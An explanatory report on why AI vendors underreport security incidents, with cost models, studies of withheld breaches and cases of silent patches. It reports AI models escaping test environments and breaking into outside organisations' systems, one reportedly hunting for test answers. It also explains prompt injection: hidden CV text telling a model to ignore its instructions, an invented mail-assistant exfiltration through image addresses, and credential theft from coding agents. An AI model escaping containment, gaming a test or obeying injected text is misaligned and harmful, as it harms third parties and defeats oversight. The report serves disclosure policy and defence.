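# Incentives for AI vendors to underreport security incidents, and how to counter them

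## How an AI security failure becomes known outside the vendor

AI vendors are companies that develop AI models or sell products that run on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the largest. Like all software, theirs has security flaws, and attackers sometimes get into their systems. AI has added another kind of failure, in which a model that a vendor is testing or running breaks into someone else's computers. The vendor usually has the logs, the code and the staff who could explain what happened, so it largely decides whether anyone else finds out. It often does better by staying silent. Underreporting is the gap between the failures that happen and those that customers, authorities and researchers can learn about.

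### Three kinds of event under one name

People use "AI security incident" for three different things. In the most familiar case, an outsider breaks into the vendor's systems. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, detected an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

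The phrase also covers a flaw in a product, even one that nobody has exploited. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a security report should contain when it concerns an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Their examples of product flaws include ShareLeak, in Microsoft's agent-building tool Copilot Studio.

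Another kind of failure is a model acting on other people's systems without permission, which the Hugging Face break-in turned out to involve. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and carried out the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. The same event was therefore an attack on one vendor and a containment failure at another. For five days before OpenAI's disclosure, the public had only Hugging Face's account. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry of 20 July in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the break-in to "an autonomous AI agent" and does not name OpenAI, which had not yet disclosed its role.

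The kind of incident affects who is harmed and who is likely to notice. When an outsider breaks in, the vendor is a victim and has its own reasons to investigate. A product flaw endangers customers, and an outside researcher may be the first to find it. When a model itself causes the incident, the harm falls on a third party who may have no dealings with the vendor. Conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, assumes a malicious attacker and a victim who operates the system. They distinguish the OpenAI case and a similar one at Anthropic from the incidents their proposal covers, because in both cases the AI caused the incident. A reporting form that requires the victim to identify an attacker is poorly suited to such cases.

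### The vocabulary of flaws and reports

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant that reads its email and can search its files, and hidden text in an incoming message can make the assistant send a file to a stranger. That is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. If a stranger uses it to get a file, the company has had a security incident, an event in which a person or an AI model accesses, damages or misuses systems or data without permission. If the assistant tries to send the file but a network filter stops it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

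Definitions of an incident differ. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues) uses a cybersecurity definition, under which an incident "actually or potentially" endangers a system, so the blocked file would count. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to real-world events that have led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between public databases and law. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has occurred.

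A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public reference number that scanners, customers and researchers use to refer to the same vulnerability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these numbers, each within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) often give the product's vendor the first opportunity to assign one.

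A security advisory is a vendor's public notice of a flaw, the versions affected and the remedy. It can be very short. On 13 July 2026, Google Cloud published one in its *Security bulletins* about a missing permission check in three services. The flaw could have let one customer take over another's code repository. Google Cloud told customers they did not need to do anything.

Most advisories follow some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, which has run such exchanges since 1988, describes the process in its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Publication waits because, as OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* explains, security practitioners favour secrecy while few attackers know of a flaw and wide publicity once many do. In a bug bounty, the vendor also pays outsiders for reporting flaws, on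 its own terms. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) reports that the company awarded more than $13 million over the previous year.

### The decisions between a failure and a public record

Eight decisions separate an AI security failure from a public record of it. Vendors do not always make them in this order, and a victim or whoever discovered the failure can sometimes force the last one.

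| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Look for failures | The vendor, through what it logs, keeps and searches | Almost nothing |
| Notice one | The vendor's monitors and staff; sometimes a customer, victim or researcher | Only what the outsider came across |
| Classify it | The vendor's security and legal staff | The reply to a finder, if one comes |
| Fix it | The vendor; for installed software, the customer too | A new version, or at most a change in behaviour |
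| Assign an identifier | Often the vendor, as CNA | A CVE record or the lack of one |
| Tell those affected | The vendor, within contracts and law | A private notice, for those who receive it |
| Tell an authority | The vendor, which judges whether the event meets the legal threshold | Usually nothing, unless the authority publishes |
| Publish | The vendor, unless a finder or victim goes first | An advisory or a blog post |

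Outsiders know least about whether a vendor looks for incidents and whether anyone notices them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a rare view of both. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three cases of a model breaking into a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. SecurityWeek reported in September that Anthropic had overlooked a batch of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all four might well have stayed undiscovered.

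Automated monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The figure is not specific to security incidents, for which it could be quite different, because users complain about outages but may not notice that a stranger has copied their files.

### Hosted and installed software

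Installed software runs on the customer's machines, so to fix a flaw, the vendor must release a new version and persuade customers to install it. This is difficult without mentioning that something was wrong. Customers can check which version they have, and a researcher can compare the new one with the old.

Most AI assistants are hosted services that run on the vendor's machines. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the vendor, who prepares a fix, from the deployer, who applies it, and notes that a cloud provider may be both. The fix then passes between teams inside one company, and no outsider has to know. Customers have no version to check. A silent patch, meaning a security fix made without telling users that there was a flaw, therefore takes no effort. With an AI model, even the person who found the flaw may be unsure whether it was fixed, because the same prompt can produce different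 output on different days and an attack that fails once may work later.

Microsoft stressed in 2022 that fixing a hosted service protects every user at once, whereas customers can be slow to update installed software. But cloud providers also treated this convenience as a reason not to disclose flaws. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), they used to disclose flaws they had fixed in their services only if customers had to act. Microsoft then promised to issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers need not act, and SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reported the same change at Google. Neither promise covers flaws that the company rates below critical.

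Even a customer with nothing to install may need to find out whether anyone read its data while the flaw was open, change passwords or warn its own clients. The usual argument for withholding details, that attackers will strike before customers have patched, is also much weaker once everyone has the fix.

### Flaws that a vendor can reduce but not remove

That last point assumes that the repair works, but some AI flaws have no complete repair. The best-known example is prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview,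 and the model may do so.

The older attack in the title, SQL injection, inserts commands into a database through an input such as a web form. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which ensure the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Developers can train the model to give priority to their own instructions, mark outside text as data, or screen for known tricks. Each measure lowers the odds of a successful attack, but David C doubts that any will ever rule one out, and recommends limiting what the system can do, so that an assistant reading a stranger's email has no more privileges than the stranger.

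Coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw normally waits for the vendor to fix it before publishing, is hard to apply to AI. Bieringer and colleagues note that attacks on AI often work across many models and vary from query to query, so a vendor may have no specific flaw to fix. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would give vendors time to adapt.

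It also lets the vendor and the finder disagree about whether there is a flaw. The vendor can answer that models are known to be open to such tricks, and that one more wording that gets past a filter is nothing new. The CVE rules partly support this, since getting round an inherently imperfect defence does not normally count as a vulnerability. The finder can reply that a stranger used an email to take a customer's file, which no reasonable understanding of the product would allow. The finder seems to have the stronger argument when the damage depends on tools and data that the vendor connected to the model, because the vendor can change those connections. The vendor's answer is stronger when the finder has only coaxed the model into unwanted wording.

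### One flaw on its way down

Suppose the vendor hosts the invented mail assistant and introduces the flaw in an update on 2 March. Hidden text in an email can now make the assistant look up a file and append its contents to the web address of a picture on the attacker's server. When the picture loads on the user's screen, the request sends the file's contents to that server.

The vendor keeps detailed logs for thirty days and does not search them for anything like this. If no one else finds the flaw, a later update that changes how pictures load could close it by accident, without anyone ever knowing it existed.

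Suppose a researcher does find the flaw and reports it through the bug bounty on 20 April. The employee who opens the report may file it under "model behaviour", outside the programme, and then it would also go no further. But in this case a colleague objects, and the engineers confirm the flaw. They search the logs, which go back to 21 March, and see no sign of abuse, so they record a vulnerability but no incident. That record hides the fact that they don't know whether anyone abused the flaw in its first nineteen days, which the logs don't cover.

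Two days later the vendor blocks pictures from unfamiliar addresses, which stops the researcher's demonstration from working. Customers see no difference. The vendor is its own CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). It rates the flaw below critical and assigns no identifier, so scanners and databases will never list it. The vendor finds no victim in its logs, so it notifies no customers. Because there is no known harm, its lawyers conclude that it doesn't have to report the flaw to any authority. The researcher wants to publish, but the bounty terms require the vendor's consent, and the vendor prefers to wait.

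Nobody in this story has lied, so a rule against false statements would not apply. The outcome resulted largely from the choice to keep logs for thirty days, which somebody probably made to save on storage or to protect users' privacy.

### Who needs the data, and when it is reliable

A record of failures is complete if it includes every event of the kind it claims to cover, and timely if it arrives while the reader can still act. It is accurate if the facts are right and the unknowns are marked, and comparable if different vendors describe similar events in similar terms. How much each quality matters depends on the reader.

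Customers most need to learn quickly and accurately which service was affected, between which dates, and whose data was exposed. A customer of the mail assistant would find even "2 March to 22 April, no logs before 21 March" quite useful. Completeness matters to customers for the products they use, and comparability matters mostly when they are choosing between vendors.

An authority needs every vendor to report every event above its threshold, or it will focus on the vendors that report candidly. It can accept an early report that is partly wrong, as long as the vendor corrects it later. It also needs shared definitions for even basic facts. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft template includes an incident's start, end and detection dates without defining them, so one company could give the end date as the day it fixed the system and another as the day the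 harm stopped.

Researchers can wait months for their data, but to count incidents they need it to be complete and comparable, and it is rarely either. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Of the nine incident collections that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed, five rely on public material such as research papers and press reports, so they cannot include incidents that a vendor has kept to itself. Even a correct count can mislead, because it can rise without any new incidents. The number of publicly known break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests rose from zero in early July 2026 to four in September, though all four had taken place before Anthropic began its search.

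## Estimating what a vendor gains and loses by reporting

A vendor that finds a security incident nobody else knows about can report it or keep quiet. Reporting has costs that are close to certain, such as lawyers' fees, notices to customers, lost sales and lawsuits. Silence costs nothing unless the incident comes out, and then it usually costs more than an early report would have. A simple model of the choice needs four quantities:

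- R, the cost of reporting now
- q, the chance that a concealed incident comes out anyway
- D, the extra damage if outsiders discover the concealment, mainly lost trust
- F, the penalty for failing to report

If the incident comes out, the vendor pays R as well as D and F, because customers and courts still react to the incident itself. The average cost of silence is therefore q(R + D + F), and silence is cheaper when

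q(R + D + F) < R

In an invented example, R is $10 million, D is $5 million, F is $15 million and q is 0.2. Reporting costs $10 million, while silence costs an average of 0.2 × (10 + 5 + 15) = $6 million. Silence is therefore cheaper on average, even though the vendor will lose $30 million in one case out of five.

Reporting becomes the vendor's better choice if q rises above R / (R + D + F), which is one third here. If q stays at 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 35 to have the same effect. The other option is to reduce the cost of reporting. If confidentiality or legal protection cuts R to 4, silence costs 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 on average, slightly more than reporting. This assumes the protection also lowers R for a vendor that concealed the incident. If it covers only vendors that report, silence still costs 6 on average, so the case for reporting is stronger.

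Penalties are a poor substitute for a decent chance of discovery, because the fine needed grows very quickly as q falls. With R and D as above:

| Chance that a concealed incident comes out | Penalty above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million |
| 20% | $35 million |
| 10% | $85 million |
| 5% | $185 million |
| 1% | $985 million |

The model also implies that a vendor may report minor incidents and hide serious ones. Suppose a minor incident costs 2 to report and a serious one costs 40. Silence has an expected cost of 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 for the minor incident and 0.2 × 60 = 12 for the serious one, so the vendor reports only the minor one. The record would then be missing the incidents that matter most to anyone relying on it. This result assumes that q, D and F stay the same as incidents get worse. In practice, a serious incident has more victims and more people who know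 about it, so q should rise too, but in this example it would have to exceed two thirds before the vendor did better by reporting.

### Raising the chance of discovery with audits

A regulator can raise q by inspecting vendors. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, worked out how much inspection it would take. Their model has two identical firms and a regulator. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The regulator audits firms at random and fines any firm with an unreported breach.

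In this model, a firm reports only if the probability of an audit is at least its disclosure cost divided by the sum of that cost and the fine. This is the threshold for q given above, with audits as the only route to discovery and no separate term for lost trust. Without audits, a firm will not report, however large the fine. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme arrive at more than 40,000 audits per period, which they regard as over-regulation.

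The estimate is much more favorable for a law that covers only the developers of the most capable AI models, because there are few of them and a regulator could plausibly inspect half of them every year. But the estimate also assumes that an audit finds every breach, which would be difficult at an AI company. An inspector might have to search millions of model transcripts, and could not search logs that the company had already deleted.

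### Choosing how hard to look

A vendor can only report or conceal an incident it has found. If an incident it never found comes out anyway, customers may be just as angry, so the vendor still incurs R and D, but it may escape F because it did not hide anything it knew. In the worked example, not finding the incident costs the vendor 0.2 × 15 = 3, compared with 6 for concealing it and 10 for reporting it.

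Now suppose a legislature raises F to 40. Concealment then costs 0.2 × 55 = 11, which is more than reporting costs, so a vendor that has found an incident will report it. Failing to detect the incident still costs only 3, so the higher fine does nothing to encourage vendors to look for incidents. Looking is worthwhile only if early detection saves the vendor more than 7 plus the cost of monitoring. It may well save that much when an intruder is inside the vendor's own network, but this is less likely when the vendor's model has harmed a third party.

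Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled this problem for products in general. In the model, a firm does not know at first how much harm its product will cause, but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the firm found something bad or never tested, so it loses only some of its sales by staying silent. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm can't hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms test.

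Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes firms reveal more of what they know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more information, and the public at least sees the favourable part. This defence of voluntary disclosure is weaker for security incidents. A duty to disclose would still discourage vendors from looking for incidents, but the public would gain less from what vendors chose to disclose. A drug company that tests a product may learn that it is safer than people feared, which is useful to patients. A vendor that searches its logs can at best announce that it found nothing, and customers have little reason to believe it.

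Liability can change the result. If firms must compensate for all harm, even when they were careful, customers in the model no longer need to know about the risk, and the disclosure rule has no effect. Under a negligence rule, where firms pay only if they were careless, the original problem returns. Full compensation for AI incidents seems unlikely any time soon, since victims who have not noticed a break-in cannot claim for it.

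A duty to report may make firms look harder for breaches. Laube and Böhme point out that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm hid it or missed it. If the regulator fines both, missing a breach costs the firm as much as hiding it. That cost is 6 in the original example, or 11 with the higher fine, which is more than reporting costs. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds, in a companion model, that firms may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, depending on how the regulator enforces the rule. So the effect of a reporting duty on monitoring depends on whether the fine also covers breaches the vendor should have noticed but didn't. Honest firms with imperfect detectors would pay that fine too. These results are all theoretical, and it would be useful to know how much monitoring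 vendors did before and after a reporting law.

### Attacks that listed companies withheld

The evidence on concealment itself is better. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. By this definition, companies withheld 47 attacks. They disclosed another 143 no later than outsiders discovered them, and treated the remaining 86 as immaterial after the attacks came to light.

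| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Share price change around the news, over a few days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price change over about a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |

The price changes, measured relative to the whole market, fit the prediction that companies publish mild attacks and hide serious ones. The severity index, which is based on factors such as the type of data and the number of records stolen, also fits it, but the difference is small and only weakly significant. The companies' own damage estimates show a larger gap, 1.81% of market value against 0.62%, but only 32 companies across the two groups gave one.

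Investors can't fully punish a company's silence because they usually don't know whether it has any news to report. If they knew it was withholding bad news, they would assume the worst, and the company would do better to publish. Without that knowledge, they can only mark the shares down by the chance that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the typical damage of a hidden attack. A manager gains from publishing only when the actual damage is smaller than that markdown.

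Amir and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the worst attack a manager would still disclose, the worst attack does twice the average damage, or 1.44%. Dividing that by the 3.56% for withheld attacks gives 40%, which means managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of a hidden attack.

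This figure is fragile. Without the assumption about even spread, the method gives a minimum of 20%, and with the companies' own damage estimates it gives 69%. The whole calculation also depends on the fall after disclosed attacks, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The figure measures what investors suspect, whereas q is the chance that a concealed attack comes out. These data can't be used to estimate q because they don't include attacks that stayed secret.

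The study also has data on what affects q. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer stock analysts following them, 9.9 on average against 14.1, and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. The law seems to matter as well. Companies incorporated in states that require notice of certain breaches to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, against 19.0% elsewhere. But the lower figure is based on only 51 attacks, about six of which were withheld.

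The results conflict on D, the extra damage from concealment. Among the 38 companies that estimated their damage, shares of those that had withheld the attack fell by about 2.3 percentage points more than the damage would explain. When Amir and colleagues used state of incorporation to correct for companies choosing which attacks to withhold, they found no clear extra penalty. State of incorporation predicts withholding only weakly, so this correction is imprecise. D could be close to zero or a couple of per cent of a company's value, so a regulator would be unwise to count on the stock market to punish concealment.

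The model treats a vendor as a single person, but managers can have their own reasons to keep quiet. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of attacks. Managers were less likely to trade on the information before disclosure when state law clearly required a report than when it left the decision to their judgement.

Some reports are late for reasons other than a vendor's calculation of gains and losses. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, companies had disclosed 90% of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people within a year, while larger breaches took up to 18 months to reach a similar level. The article suggests that attackers who want large datasets are better at covering their tracks, though the pattern would also fit companies hiding their worst cases. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information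 Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, lists another cause of delay, the gap between what a forensic investigation produces and what a legal form requires.

### The price of admitting a flaw

The market usually reacts mildly when companies disclose breaches, though studies disagree about the size of the reaction. Laube and Böhme cite a study that found a loss of 2.1% of market value within two days, while Amir and colleagues cite others that found no significant effect. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices fell only briefly after a company's first publicly disclosed hack, although the attack affected company policies for up to five years.

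R may be larger than studies of published attacks suggest, and vendors may have more to fear. If companies hide their worst attacks, these studies mostly measure the mild ones. Share prices also don't reflect all of a company's reasons to stay silent. Amir and colleagues note that lawsuits follow almost every data breach that becomes public, whether or not the company disclosed it. A company avoids these lawsuits if it stays silent and the breach never becomes public.

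Announcing a vulnerability is different from admitting a break-in, since there may be no victim. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that software vendors lost about 0.6% of their market value on average when a vulnerability became public. The loss was larger for small vendors, in competitive markets and when no patch was available. A vendor that follows these incentives will fix the flaw before announcing it, as coordinated disclosure also recommends. Vendors have less incentive to announce flaws that have no complete fix, such as prompt injection, because they can't limit the loss by fixing the flaw first.

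Disclosure also pushes vendors to release patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared when vulnerabilities became public with when vendors released patches. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Faster patches are good for customers, but the engineering time diverted from other work is part of R. The finding also means that the public loses more from silence than the vendor does, because a vendor can take longer to fix a flaw that it keeps quiet.

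### Applying the results to AI developers

Most of the numbers above come from share prices, but many AI developers are privately held and have no daily price that can fall. Their investors set a valuation each time the company raises money, so the damage from bad news probably depends heavily on timing. A developer in the middle of a funding round has a strong reason to delay disclosure by a month. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a November 2025 opinion post, argues that a company that discloses a flaw or misuse of its product risks a lower valuation, a damaged reputation and attention from regulators, "while its silent competitors go unpunished". The argument is plausible, but the post gives no figures, and there is little public evidence of how much disclosure has harmed any AI developer.

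An AI incident may barely affect the share price of a large listed company with many other businesses, such as Google or Microsoft. In the data of Amir and colleagues, the companies that treated their attacks as immaterial were the largest, worth $85 billion on average, compared with $48 billion for those that disclosed and $27 billion for those that withheld. A large company often doesn't need to hide an incident from investors, because it can truthfully say that the incident is too small to matter to them, even though it may matter a great deal to a customer whose files a stranger has copied.

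The chance of discovery could be lower for AI than in these older data. Customers and card companies often notice a theft of payment data, and hackers sometimes publish what they stole. A flaw in a hosted AI service can appear and disappear without leaving anything on a customer's machine. When a model breaks into someone else's system during a test, there may be no criminal trying to profit from the stolen data, and so no fraud to trace. But journalists, rivals and outside researchers watch frontier developers closely, and people at AI companies talk to each other. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

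The finding about faster patches applies only partly to AI vendors. If a vendor has already fixed a hosted service when it discloses the flaw, disclosure can't speed up the fix. But if the vendor has only blocked one version of an attack, disclosure should still help, because customers and researchers can test whether the rest of the flaw remains.

R itself may also be larger for an AI developer than for a retailer. A model that leaks files or breaks out of a test casts doubt on the product the developer sells, while the theft of a retailer's customer records gives shoppers no reason to think less of its goods.

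### Reasons to disclose anyway

Vendors sometimes publish incidents they could probably have kept secret, and this can be rational. The model above leaves out any benefit from reporting. In the worked example, a benefit of 5 changes the decision, because it lowers the net cost of reporting from 10 to 5, while silence still costs 6. If the benefit exceeds 10, the vendor will publish even if nobody could otherwise find out.

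The most obvious benefit a vendor might gain from reporting is trust. A customer choosing between two AI vendors may prefer the one that has described its failures in detail, and a regulator may inspect that vendor less often. Amir and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gordon and colleagues, which found that companies gained market value when they voluntarily disclosed information about their security. The study is weak evidence that a vendor would gain by admitting a break-in, because it covered security information in general, much of which can be flattering, and companies with good security presumably have more to disclose.

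A better argument is that each concealed incident can expose the others. Suppose the vendor in the worked example conceals two incidents, and that if either comes out, investigators will find the other. The chance that at least one comes out is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the vendor then bears the cost of both, so the expected cost of silence is 0.36 × 60 = 21.6. Reporting both costs 20, so reporting is now cheaper, though it wasn't for a single incident. With five linked incidents, silence costs about 101 and reporting costs 50. A vendor that expects to have many incidents, as any large AI developer should, therefore has a reason to adopt a policy of reporting even when each incident looks cheaper to hide. The argument fails if the vendor can easily keep one incident from leading investigators to the others, or if the people who decide expect to leave before the incidents come out.

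One company's disclosure can also give its rivals more reason to report, because customers and journalists start to ask whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. Their questions raise both q and the embarrassment of having said nothing. Anthropic searched its own transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, which fits this account and contradicts the claim that silent competitors go unpunished. But this is only one example, and Anthropic had more to lose by staying quiet because it sells itself on safety.

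Finally, reporting an incident can be good advertising. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used Claude in a sophisticated hacking campaign, it described an attack too fast for human hackers to match. As the Takshashila post recounts, Anthropic also argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence, and that this is a reason to keep developing such models. The report was useful to defenders and also showed potential customers that the product was powerful, though this commercial benefit does not make the facts wrong.

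Vendors gain most from publishing incidents in which a model does something remarkable or the company catches a skilled attacker, and this affects which incidents they choose to publish. A database left open to the internet by mistake doesn't make the vendor or its model look powerful, and the vendor has to notify just as many customers. Counting incidents from vendors' own blogs would therefore probably overestimate how often AI failures involve impressive models and underestimate how often they involve ordinary carelessness.

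## Checking whether a security fix was announced

Vendors fix many more failures than they write about, and a fix changes the product. An outsider who notices the change can look for an announcement, and a fix without one is a silent patch.

A delay between releasing a security fix and announcing it can be normal. *Fixseeker* (2025), a study of silent fixes in open-source software, notes that guidelines for coordinated disclosure advise developers not to mention security in the note attached to a code change, because attackers may read the note before users have updated. Developers are supposed to announce the fix later, so a silent patch becomes underreporting if no announcement ever follows.

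### How outsiders find silent patches

The person who reported a flaw can repeat the attack. If it stops working, the vendor has probably changed something, though one failed attempt proves little with an AI model. An attack that still works is better evidence that the flaw remains, and it can contradict the official record. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, found 94 advisories whose test attack still succeeded on the supposedly patched version. Some of these advisories may only have given the wrong version number, so *X.js* also tested the latest releases. Two packages, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads, were still vulnerable, although every advisory listed their latest release as safe.

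With installed software, a researcher can also compare the old and new versions. This takes skill, because a security fix often looks like routine maintenance. *Favia* (2026), which describes a tool for finding such fixes, gives an example of two very similar changes to the same kind of code, only one of which fixed a vulnerability.

Once a vendor discloses a flaw, the dates show how long it waited. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a study of software that confines code run by AI agents, compared the dates of code changes, releases and disclosures. For Cloud Hypervisor, the time from disclosure to fixed release was 0 days, because the advisory and the fix came out together. For gVisor it was −165 days, because the fix was released more than five months before the flaw became public. An earlier version of the study's method counted both as fast patching, even though anyone who stayed on an old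 release of gVisor went those five months without a warning.

Changes to release notes and documentation around the date of a suspected fix are worth checking. A new warning in a manual may be the only public sign that someone reported a problem. Bounty payments can also help, since vendors rarely pay for reports they consider worthless. A payment with no matching advisory is worth investigating, although it doesn't prove that the vendor accepts there was a vulnerability.

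### Three bounties and no advisory

The best-documented AI case combines several of these clues. Security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied coding agents that run in GitHub Actions, a service for automating jobs on software projects. They found that outsiders could use prompt injection to make agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub leak a project's credentials, such as the keys to its paid AI account.

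| Vendor and product | Report | Bounty | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | $100, November 2025 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | Resolved October to November 2025 | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | February 2026 | $500, March 2026 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

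Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026, about six months after the report to Anthropic. The same day, Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three vendors had issued an advisory, assigned a CVE identifier, or answered The Register's questions. The date of GitHub's report and the period of Google's fix are less certain than the rest because they come from a minor site, VibecodedThis, in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

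Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could reach credentials. When he showed that it could, Anthropic privately raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It then paid the smallest of the three bounties, so the size of a bounty is a poor guide to severity. The new documentation warned that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection" and should only review trusted contributions.

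GitHub at first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. According to Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), GitHub reopened the report after he pointed to code in the product meant to prevent this kind of leak. It then paid him and described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

These changes were partial. Guan said in an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google's agent kept the same tools. He also said the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

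Users on older versions had the least protection. Developers often "pin" a tool to one version so that an update can't unexpectedly break their work, and Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that vulnerability scanners could not flag the problem for these users without a CVE identifier. This matters most for the Anthropic and Google tools, because Copilot Agent is a hosted service.

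Nobody has published a count of exposed projects. The number may be small for Anthropic's tool, because GitHub by default withholds credentials when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project. Only projects that had loosened that setting were at risk from strangers.

Anthropic's documentation edit gave new users sound advice. Existing users had little reason to reread the documentation, and those who did would not have learned that someone had demonstrated credential theft. Existing users needed to know that to decide whether to replace their keys.

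Vendors can handle flaws of this kind differently. In August 2026, researchers presented more critical flaws in coding agents, this time those made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, all three vendors released mitigations and Anthropic assigned a CVE identifier.

### When the fix is public but the warning is not

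Guan also reported two flaws in the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sandbox lets users restrict which internet addresses the agent's code can contact. One flaw made a setting for blocking all traffic allow all of it. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code on 26 November 2025, but in its release notes mentioned only a fix to "proxy DNS resolution". The flaw's public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), lists it under a component called Sandbox Runtime, with a severity of 1.8 out of 10, so someone searching for flaws in Claude Code could easily miss it.

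The other flaw let code reach addresses the user had not approved. It was in the product from 20 October 2025, and Guan reported it on 3 April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its own staff had already found the flaw, published the corrected code on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March. Anthropic therefore closed his report as a duplicate. It assigned no CVE identifier and, according to Guan, left the fix out of the release notes.

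Guan accepts those dates, which are to Anthropic's credit because its staff were looking for flaws and found one. Guan and Anthropic disagree about whether publishing the code counts as telling users. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying of the code change that "Anyone can view" it. Guan replied that a CVE identifier may be optional but an advisory is not, because people with a broken sandbox think they are protected. He has the better argument, since an ordinary user would not learn from a line of corrected code that a restriction they had relied on for five months could fail.

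### What customers of hosted services could not find out

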